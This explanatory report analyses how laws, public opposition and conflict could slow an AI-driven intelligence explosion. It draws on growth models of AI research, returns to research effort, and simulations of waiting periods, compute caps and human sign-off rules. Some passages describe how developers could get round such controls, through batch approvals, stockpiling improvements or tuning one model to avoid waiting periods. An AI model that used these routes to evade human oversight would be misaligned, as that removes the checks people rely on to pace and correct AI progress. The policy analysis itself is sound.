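# How regulation, public opposition and war could slow an intelligence explosion

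## Feedback loops in AI research and what the estimates leave out

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would depend on a feedback loop in which better AI improves software, chip designs or chip factories, and those improvements make AI better still. Several groups of researchers have estimated how likely such a loop is to speed up once AI does the research. Their estimates are based mainly on the technical strength of the loop and usually leave out laws, public opposition and war.

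I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He was too sure, because, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop can die out if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if one step has to wait for a scarce input. Better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools, for example, and that loop has not led to an explosion.

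Good's argument requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case of capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The looser definition at the head of this section comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion that runs on software alone.

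### Three loops and their time lags

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits Good's single loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the tuning that follows a model's main training run. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and also mine the raw materials.

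Each loop has a delay. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, though tuning an existing model takes much less. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that replacing the world's stock of AI chips takes roughly 12 months, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. A new chip factory takes years to build. All these delays might shrink as AI gets better at engineering.

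The authors expect the loops to start in that order, and the lags are only one reason. AI companies can generate their own data on software research and observe their own staff. Much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and chip research requires physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI. There are therefore three plausible kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion adds chip technology, and a full-stack explosion adds chip production as well.

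They also estimate how far each loop could go before it hits physical limits, measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Software could add about 13 orders of magnitude, chip technology about 6 more, and chip production about 5 beyond that. In recent years, a thousandfold rise in effective compute has come with a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, software alone would be worth about four such jumps. The physical limits are therefore far off, and whether AI approaches them quickly depends on diminishing returns.

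### Returns to research effort

The standard measure of those returns is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is the total over time, so 200 people working for a year count twice as much as 100 people would.

To see why the value 1 matters, suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. The company has put in 100 units of effort so far and takes a year to put in 100 more, which doubles the total.

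- With r = 1, software efficiency doubles over that year, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 200 units of effort, twice the workforce supplies them, and it again takes a year.
- With r = 2, efficiency quadruples. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three.
- With r = 0.5, efficiency rises by only about 41%. The next doubling takes 17 months, the one after that two years, and the loop fizzles.

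Human population growth worked like the middle case for a long time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, reports that the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people meant more farmers, and also more people thinking up better ways to farm. Such acceleration ends near a physical limit, where r drops below 1 and the growth curve flattens into an S.

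Davidson and colleagues put r for software at around 1, possibly slightly higher. The measurements they draw on range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for general problem solvers, with 1.1 for linear programming and about 1.4 for training image classifiers. For chip technology, they start from a historical value of about 5. They cut it to 3 because thinking is only part of what goes into hardware research, double it because better chips also allow more capable models, and then lower it to about 4 to account for ideas running out. They put r for chip production robustly above 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and improvements in robot design would raise it further.

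The r values add when loops run together, so the odds rise with each loop. The odds below are those of Davidson and colleagues.

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Longest time lag | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months, to train a model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build a factory | About 90% |

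Davidson and colleagues call their note rough and attach "very roughly" to some of the figures. The figures are odds, with no date attached, that progress will accelerate once AI has fully taken over the work, meaning that each step forward (GPT-3 to GPT-4, say) comes sooner than the last. A process that sped up by a few per cent per step would count, though it would not compress years into months. Replacing human researchers with AI might instead make progress much faster in one jump and then no faster. That would not count as acceleration, but Davidson and colleagues would still be willing to call it an explosion.

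### The missing deduction

All three percentages are technical estimates, meaning the probability that a loop accelerates if no human bottleneck intervenes. A human bottleneck is a limit on AI progress that comes from law, politics, public resistance, voluntary restraint or conflict, not from technology. Davidson and colleagues' companion note covers "technological likelihood only" and ignores regulation and cultural constraints, and their main essay adds conflict to the list. In both, they write that the all-things-considered likelihood, or overall estimate, is lower, but they do not say how much lower or whether the reduction is the same for each kind of explosion.

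A full-stack explosion has the best technical odds, but people would probably also have the most opportunities to obstruct it. A software explosion could take place inside existing data centres, perhaps within one company, and could be well under way before a legislature noticed. A full-stack explosion takes years and needs mines, construction sites, power stations and the cooperation of many countries. At each step, somebody could refuse a permit or block a shipment.

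Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, because most of the computing power and leading developers are there, so a single government could in principle regulate it. A full-stack explosion could move elsewhere, and they expect it to favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and Saudi Arabia. They therefore treat regulation as affecting where an explosion happens, but don't use it to revise the 90%.

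### The evidence in September 2026

AI now does much of the research work that humans still did in March 2025. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit share of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development by itself, while people supervised only in broad terms. By August that share had reached 26%. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to take over most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

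AI can automate a large share of research work while speeding up progress much less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold since 2024, and that the median researcher in a poll put their output at about four times what it would otherwise be. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared these figures with the company's own assessment that its overall research speed-up was "well short of" twofold. Both can be true because research depends on computing power as well as labour, and faster coders still have to wait for chips. METR's note estimated that overall research would double in speed at around a 3.5-fold gain per researcher, and suggested that this could happen within a year or so.

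Some researchers doubt that these figures show a feedback loop. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's process, while others see only people using better tools. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, called the companies' talk of self-improvement a "hype train". The growth from 1% to 26% in five months is hard to dismiss as only hype, but it doesn't show whether progress will keep speeding up once the figure nears 100%.

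For that, Chan and colleagues use r, with values taken from Ho and Whitfill (2025). Their paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared the number of published papers with efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

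If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. At the average of the estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, as doublings have recently. Progress becomes ten times faster after between eight and nine doublings, and nine doublings take 17 months in total.

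If the same series continued forever, it would add up to only about 19 months, at which point software quality would be infinite. Chan and colleagues say that such models break down in the limit, but the problem starts earlier. From the third doubling onward, each doubling takes less than the three months needed for a frontier training run. For that pace to hold, training must get shorter, each new model must bring several doublings at once, or most of the gains must come from tuning existing models.

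### Four technical frictions

Chan and colleagues list long training runs among four frictions that could slow the loop, but they have no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold it back. The best theoretical treatment is Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which focuses on what he calls generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If generation time has a minimum, however small, capabilities cannot become infinite by any finite date. They can still grow faster than any exponential, because the minimum does not limit how much each trip around the loop adds.

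The parameter r measures diminishing returns, and the estimates suggest the feedback loop could overcome them. Hard-to-automate tasks are a separate concern, because the tasks AI cannot do limit how fast the rest can proceed. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation across both software and hardware could overcome this limit, but there is little data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

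The technical case is easiest to challenge on the fourth friction, the supply of compute and data. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. Synthetic data has made up for the shortage in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and AI research looks more like coding than biology in this respect.

Compute is a harder problem because researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a software explosion by definition cannot depend on getting more chips. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where compute accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research output. With compute held fixed, a growing AI workforce strengthens only the remaining third, so every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for a software explosion.

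That adjustment depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but their two specifications gave conflicting results. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software progress alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments, it still might. Another analysis, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates a middle possibility with a formula under which even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, using today's chips, would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold.

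The estimates also have errors in the other direction. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, which may make r look lower than it is. Using r also means treating a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If no number of them could, gains in ability matter more than the usual approach allows.

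Even with these considerations, the technical estimate for software stays close to even odds. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loops in AI research are getting stronger but are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and Chan and colleagues agree.

### Delay, ceiling and stop

Human bottlenecks can affect a feedback loop in three ways. A delay makes the acceleration start later but doesn't otherwise change it. A ceiling lets the acceleration start but lowers its top speed. A stop prevents it entirely. Ord briefly mentions restrictions of each type: enforced pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels, limits on how much capability may rise per month, and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement.

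A rule's details can determine whether it acts as a delay, a ceiling or a stop. A single six-month pause is a delay. A waiting period bars developers from using a new frontier model to improve later models for a set time. Because it applies to every new model, it sets a minimum time between generations and so acts as a ceiling, though an imperfect one, since each generation can still be a bigger leap. An AI R&D compute cap limits the computing power a developer may spend on research that improves AI capabilities. A loose cap is a ceiling, but one tight enough to make compute the binding input could push the feedback loop below the point where it sustains itself, which would make the cap a stop. Pacing is any deliberate effort to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so it aims for a ceiling.

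Delays, ceilings and stops affect the odds differently. The 50%, 75% and 90% probabilities have no deadline, so a pure delay doesn't change them. It lowers only the odds of an explosion by a given year. A ceiling allows some acceleration but may keep it too slow to count as an explosion. Only a lasting stop cancels the acceleration.

### Hard cases

Technical frictions and human bottlenecks are harder to separate than their definitions make them seem. A workable test is whether a given limit would disappear if people made different decisions but the technology stayed the same.

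A data centre's electricity shortage can have both political and technical causes. Anthropic lists the pace of grid expansion, alongside chip fabrication, as a possible supply-chain constraint on AI progress. But if the permit for a power line takes four years and the transformers take three, and the two waits run at the same time, abolishing the permit would save one year. That year is a human bottleneck, and the other three are a technical friction. Attributing all four years to regulation would overstate the effect of politics, while attributing them all to engineering would miss the year that a legislature could save.

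Code review is harder to classify. Anthropic reports that people now cannot review code as fast as AI produces it. This is a technical friction if people review the code because the AI makes mistakes that only they catch, but it would be a human bottleneck if a law or company policy required a person's signature even when the AI reviewed just as well. From outside a company, the two cases would look alike. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same distinction between work that AI could do at equal cost and work it actually does, and they name regulation as one reason for the gap.

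War can affect the feedback loop by causing shortages. A blockade that cuts off chips appears in a growth model as a fall in compute, just as a factory failure would. This report counts the blockade as a human bottleneck because it is caused by conflict and ends when the conflict does. An investor's decision to stop funding data centres because of disappointing returns is an ordinary commercial one, so it doesn't count unless political pressure or deliberate restraint lies behind it.

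Double counting is the main danger in these cases. The 50% estimate for a software explosion already assumes no additional chips, so a moratorium that only froze the world's computing power after full automation would not lower it further. An earlier moratorium could delay full automation, which growing compute is helping to bring about. In a full-stack explosion, the same moratorium would stop the chip production feedback loop.

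## What growth models say a human constraint would do

A law can change how much of AI research is automated and how soon each new model is used in it, but not how hard the next algorithm is to find. Economists' growth models of AI research include both of the factors a law can change. The growth model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 is the most useful for tracing a rule's effects, because it splits the feedback loop into links that researchers can measure separately.

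### The condition for acceleration

The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level. Training a system to the level of GPT-2 took about 1/700 as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019, so by this measure algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold. Each link between quantities in the model is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

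Without AI, the only feedback loop is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. If a 1% gain in efficiency increased the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, progress would speed up with the same number of researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1%, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

AI adds a second loop. Higher efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency further. The strength of this loop is the product of its links. Progress accelerates without outside help when the two loops together exceed 1:

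s + (d × p × q) > 1

- s is the response of new improvements to existing efficiency.
- d is the response of new improvements to research effort.
- p is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- q is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives the version that Cunningham and colleagues compare with data:

[d ÷ (1 − s)] × p × q > 1

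The term in square brackets is the return to R&D. It is a version of r that includes computing power in research effort, whereas the r values of 1.2 to 1.9 are based only on the number of researchers. If AI did all the research and labour were the only input, doubling efficiency would double the workforce, so p × q would equal 1 and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

Because p and r are multiplied together, halving p weakens the loop as much as halving r would. Regulation can't remove diminishing returns, but it can change p, which depends on what companies let AI do. Other rules affect other parts of the model.

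| Constraint | Where it enters | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off on each research step | p, the response of research effort to AI | Weakens the loop more as AI gets faster, and can end the acceleration |
| Ban on using AI for one kind of research | The share of efficiency gains that AI can produce | Limits the total gain from the permitted kinds |
| Freeze on new chips | Computing power, an outside input | Leaves the software condition unchanged, but removes another source of growth |
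| Slow adoption by customers | Revenue that pays for chips and data | Weakens the economic loops, but not the loop inside the company |
| Waiting period for new models | Time per trip around the loop | Slows growth and rules out infinite capability by a finite date |

### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to R&D by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing models' general ability. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points on this index. In the model's units, q is therefore about 6.5.

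For the product to exceed 1, p must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The observed gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

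Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and it describes the output of staff, who are only one input to research. If the overall gain were twofold, which is still more than the company's own assessment, the average would be about 4% per point. An average can also understate the current rate if gains have recently sped up. If the last four of the 16 points had brought one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain, the current rate would be about 19% per point, already above the threshold. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from newer systems are likely approaching that threshold.

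The threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for the main training run at the largest scale to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would be 18% at 2.5-fold and 7% at tenfold, which is below the observed 9%. The threshold also depends on how fast research effort is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to R&D is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

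The best guess is therefore that the product is around 0.6 and rising, though it could already be above 1. A human constraint would have the most influence on whether progress accelerates if the product ended up only slightly above 1. If the product ended up at 2, a rule would have to halve it to prevent acceleration.

### Research that AI could do and research that it does

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatable R&D, which AI could do, from automated R&D, which companies have actually handed over to it. Benchmarks measure the first, but p depends on the second, so a law could hold p down while benchmark scores kept rising.

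One way to estimate p is from spending. If a company buys its research inputs at the lowest cost, p equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, times a factor for how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. An old and indirect estimate of that factor is between 0.15 and 0.3. If it is 0.3, running AI would have to take up just over half of all research spending (including salaries and experiments) for p to reach the threshold. If it is 0.15, even 100% would fall slightly short. Companies don't publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the figures they would most like to see.

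A rule that requires human sign-off would reduce p, and the reduction would grow over time. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which AI works for 90 and a person must spend ten checking the result. Each project builds on the last, so they have to run in sequence. Once AI works ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, more than half of them spent on the check, and even infinitely fast AI could not get the total below ten days.

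In this example, the strength of the loop is r multiplied by the fraction of project time that AI still accounts for. If r is 1.2, that fraction must stay above 83% for progress to accelerate. It falls to 83% when AI is only 1.8 times as fast, because a project then takes 60 days and the check takes ten of them. If r is 1.9, progress accelerates until AI is about eight times as fast. After that point, progress continues but slows, because each further doubling of efficiency takes more projects and every project must wait for its check.

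Companies would look for ways around such a rule. They could run projects side by side, hire more reviewers or approve work in batches. Hiring more reviewers would count as growth in an outside input, so the acceleration would no longer be self-sustaining, though it could still be fast. Batch approval would weaken the rule, because a person who signs off 1,000 experiments at once adds little delay per experiment and probably little scrutiny.

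A ban on using AI for one kind of research could limit the overall gains from using it elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, where AI helps to improve only one. If both start out using the same amount of computing, reducing the first one's use to zero only halves the total. They use the example to explain why AI progress may come in spurts for technical reasons, but the arithmetic would be the same if a law barred the use of AI to improve the second process. The ban's effect would depend on how much of the total computing the second process used, and on whether human researchers kept improving it.

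### A freeze on new chips

A software explosion by definition runs on a fixed stock of chips, so a freeze on new chips does not directly change the condition for one to occur. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power. That conclusion holds only if extra thinking can make up for the lack of extra experiments.

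Whitfill and Wu measured how far computing power can replace researchers by looking at what companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The two inputs are substitutes if companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards computing power, and complements if companies mostly kept buying the two in step. When inputs are complements, a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

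Their first version counted raw computing power and gave 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. Their second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, and it gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a unit of computing power got cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so quickly that a frontier-size experiment got more expensive.

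The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Being wrong by the same factor every year would not matter, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

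If thinking can replace experiments, the software loop could still accelerate under a freeze on the number of chips. Cutting the number of chips would reduce the AI workforce, and in the simplest model, halving it would make every doubling of efficiency take twice as long. Each doubling would still be shorter than the last by the same proportion as without the cut, so even a permanent cut would only delay the acceleration.

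If experiments must grow with the largest models, software progress would not accelerate on its own, even without a chip freeze. It would continue mainly because companies kept adding chips, which a freeze would stop. A freeze therefore does the least to stop a software explosion in the case where one is possible, when experiments need not grow. It does much more against an AI-technology or full-stack explosion, which needs new chips whether or not experiments must grow.

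Cunningham and colleagues also describe the possibility that new algorithms help only at large scale. Algorithmic efficiency in training has grown about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In an extreme version, better algorithms raise capability only while computing power grows too, so freezing computing power would eventually stop capability from growing. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale simply because chips were plentiful. Under a long freeze, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do. A freeze might therefore slow progress more in its first years than later.

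### Slow adoption outside the AI companies

AI companies need money for chips and data, which creates loops that run through the economy. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues' full model adds the strength of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and the total must exceed 1.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people, organisations and institutions change much more slowly than the technology does. Some survey evidence fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over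 the previous three years.

Slow adoption could greatly weaken the economic loops without affecting the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. In their model, only the narrow ones affect whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates. An AI company could therefore have an accelerating loop internally while hospitals and law firms were still deciding whether to buy its product. The acceleration might stay confined to areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, or it might spread to broader abilities.

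The company would still have to pay its bills. AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but investors have financed most of their spending based on expectations of future returns, so slow adoption would hurt most if it lowered those expectations. Rules that restrict how companies may sell or deploy a model affect their finances in the same way, and local opposition to data centres raises the cost of the chips they buy with their revenue.

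How much slow adoption matters depends on the strength of the software loop. At the current estimate of about 0.6, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4 for progress to accelerate, so slow adoption could prevent acceleration. If the software loop passed 1 on its own, slow adoption would affect how fast progress accelerated but would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against an explosion that needs new chips than against one that runs on software alone.

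### A waiting period, worked through

Waiting periods make each cycle of the feedback loop take longer, but the condition above has no term for time. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, r is 1.2, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress.

In Chan and colleagues' formula, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β. λ measures the benefit of having more researchers work at the same time, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. The assumptions above make λ equal to 1 and β about 0.83, so the power is about 0.17. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 12%, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long.

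The table shows the effect of adding a three-month wait after every doubling. In one case, all research stops during the wait. In the other, research never stops, but the AI doing it is always three months behind the best AI in existence.

| Case | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings | Twentieth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 38 months | 12 months | About 20 days |
| Research stops during each wait | 68 months | 42 months | 3.7 months |
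| Research continues with AI that is three months old | About 54 months | About 26 months | Just under 2 months |

If research stops during the wait, no doubling can take less than three months, so progress can never be more than twice as fast as it was at the start. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would always take more than 30 months. Progress would keep speeding up towards that limit, but it would not compress years into months. Without the wait, progress would be about ten times its starting speed after 20 doublings.

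Research would not stop, though, because the developer would still have the previous model, its human staff and all its chips. The second row of the table therefore overstates the delay, and the third is closer to what a rule would do. In the third row, the wait adds 16 months to the first ten doublings instead of 30, and there is no ceiling, since the later doublings take less than three months each.

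A fixed wait before using new AI for research slows fast progress more than ordinary progress. At first, the AI doing the research is about three quarters as efficient as the best available. After 20 doublings it is only about a third as efficient, because efficiency then doubles more than once during the three-month wait. A fixed wait is therefore useful if the aim is to prevent an explosion while slowing normal research as little as possible.

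The example also depends on how well research can be split up. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only 41%, with r still at 1.2. Then the first ten doublings take 47 months and the next ten take 26, even with no wait. So acceleration can be much slower at the same r, and a fixed wait then has a smaller proportional effect.

Even the 41% may be too high for very large AI workforces. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models assume research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In practice, some experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide the work and share results. If the technology for coordinating them improves more slowly than their number grows, an explosion takes longer.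 If it improves slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate once and there is no explosion. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly this technology improves, so the figures in every row of the table could be too fast.

The wording of a rule would also affect the result. Developers could save up improvements until each new model contained two doublings, which would halve the number of waits. They could also keep tuning a single model, which Chan and colleagues list as a possible way around long training runs. If the rule did not count tuning as making a new model, the wait would never restart.

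### How much one slow link matters

The third case in the table is close to one that Ord analyses, in which the rate of improvement depends on how capable AI was a fixed time ago. Capability then cannot become infinite by a finite date, as with any minimum generation time. Infinite capability by a finite date would require trips around the loop to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains from them to add up without limit.

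Bigger gains can't make up for trip times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares a loop whose nth trip takes 1/n as long as its first with one whose nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 as long, which shrinks only slightly faster. Capability in the first loop never becomes infinite in finite time, even if each trip multiplies it by a huge and growing factor, while in the second it does, even if the gains shrink as 1/n. Ord thinks technical limits on generation time would probably rule out infinite growth even without a law, so a legal wait would mainly affect how fast the remaining, finite growth is.

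The loops in AI research also run at different speeds. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, improving training methods takes months, and developing a new way of printing chips takes decades. A rule about new frontier models would not restrict the fastest loops. Ord expects those to run out of improvements soon if the model doesn't change, which suggests that a waiting period for new models would target the right loop.

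Links between different kinds of research make acceleration harder to stop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years.

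A network of research feedback loops can keep accelerating even when one link slows. Suppose software and hardware research each have a loop strength of 0.8, so neither accelerates alone, and each also boosts the other with a strength of 0.3. Their combined strength, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects, is 1.1. Halving the boost that software gives to hardware lowers the combined strength only to 1.01, which is still enough to accelerate. Removing that boost lowers it to 0.8. In a single loop with a strength of 1.1, halving any link would cut the strength to 0.55.

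Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fast enough automation can overcome the bottleneck from tasks AI can't yet do, but this may not hold for legal bottlenecks. AI can learn tasks it can't yet do, but a law that reserves some tasks for people prevents their automation however capable AI becomes. If those tasks are essential and nobody finds a way around them, automation can't advance fast enough to overcome the bottleneck. Mandatory human work could therefore be a stronger constraint than a waiting period of a few months, although it is also easier to turn into a formality.

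Predicting the effect of a modest rule would be difficult even with better models. Ord shows that feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near the border between kinds of growth, and measurements of AI capability are rough. A regulator who measured a product of 1.1 could not be confident that it was above 1, or that a rule weakening the loop by 10% had ended the acceleration. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their training cycles take, which would be easier to measure than returns to research.

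Progress could still be fast after it stopped accelerating. A single tenfold jump in the speed of research would not meet any growth condition in this section, but each year would still bring what human researchers would have achieved in a decade. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit the speed of progress directly.

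## Simulated effects of waiting periods, compute caps and pauses

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has used a computer model to estimate how long particular rules would delay AI milestones. The estimates range from two or three days for postponing one training run to about a year for a tight cap on the compute used for AI R&D. They differ so much mainly because each rule restricts a different part of the feedback loop.

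### How the model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates software research at an AI developer. Human researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments together produce better software. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the next AI better at research. The model tracks two research skills: coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results.

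Three milestones matter for the policy results:

- An Automated Coder can replace a developer's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also has the taste of the best human researcher, so it can fully automate AI research.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do nearly all white-collar work.

Once AI does all the coding, even faster coding adds little, because the developer lacks the computing power to run every experiment it could write. Later acceleration comes mainly from better research taste, which lets a researcher learn more from each experiment. Progress speeds up on a fixed stock of chips if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This condition corresponds to r > 1 in the simpler growth models. In some simulations, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within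 months. In others, the acceleration fades until the developer gets more computing power.

The group runs the model many times with different parameter values and reports medians. It has data for only some of the parameters and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". It describes the step from research ability to general ability as very rough, so its results for white-collar work are less reliable than those for AI research.

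A delay also depends on when the milestones would otherwise arrive. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress.

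The group's policy explorer is an online version of the model for comparing trajectories with and without a rule. Each kind of rule changes a different input:

- A compute cap reduces the computing power available for experiments, training and running AI researchers.
- A waiting period leaves computing power alone but makes the developer use an older AI for research.
- A delay to a training run changes only when the developer spends some of its training compute.

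### Waiting periods

The most recent results come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), which responds to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The compute cap in the last row comes from a separate post by the same group.

| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
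| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D compute | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

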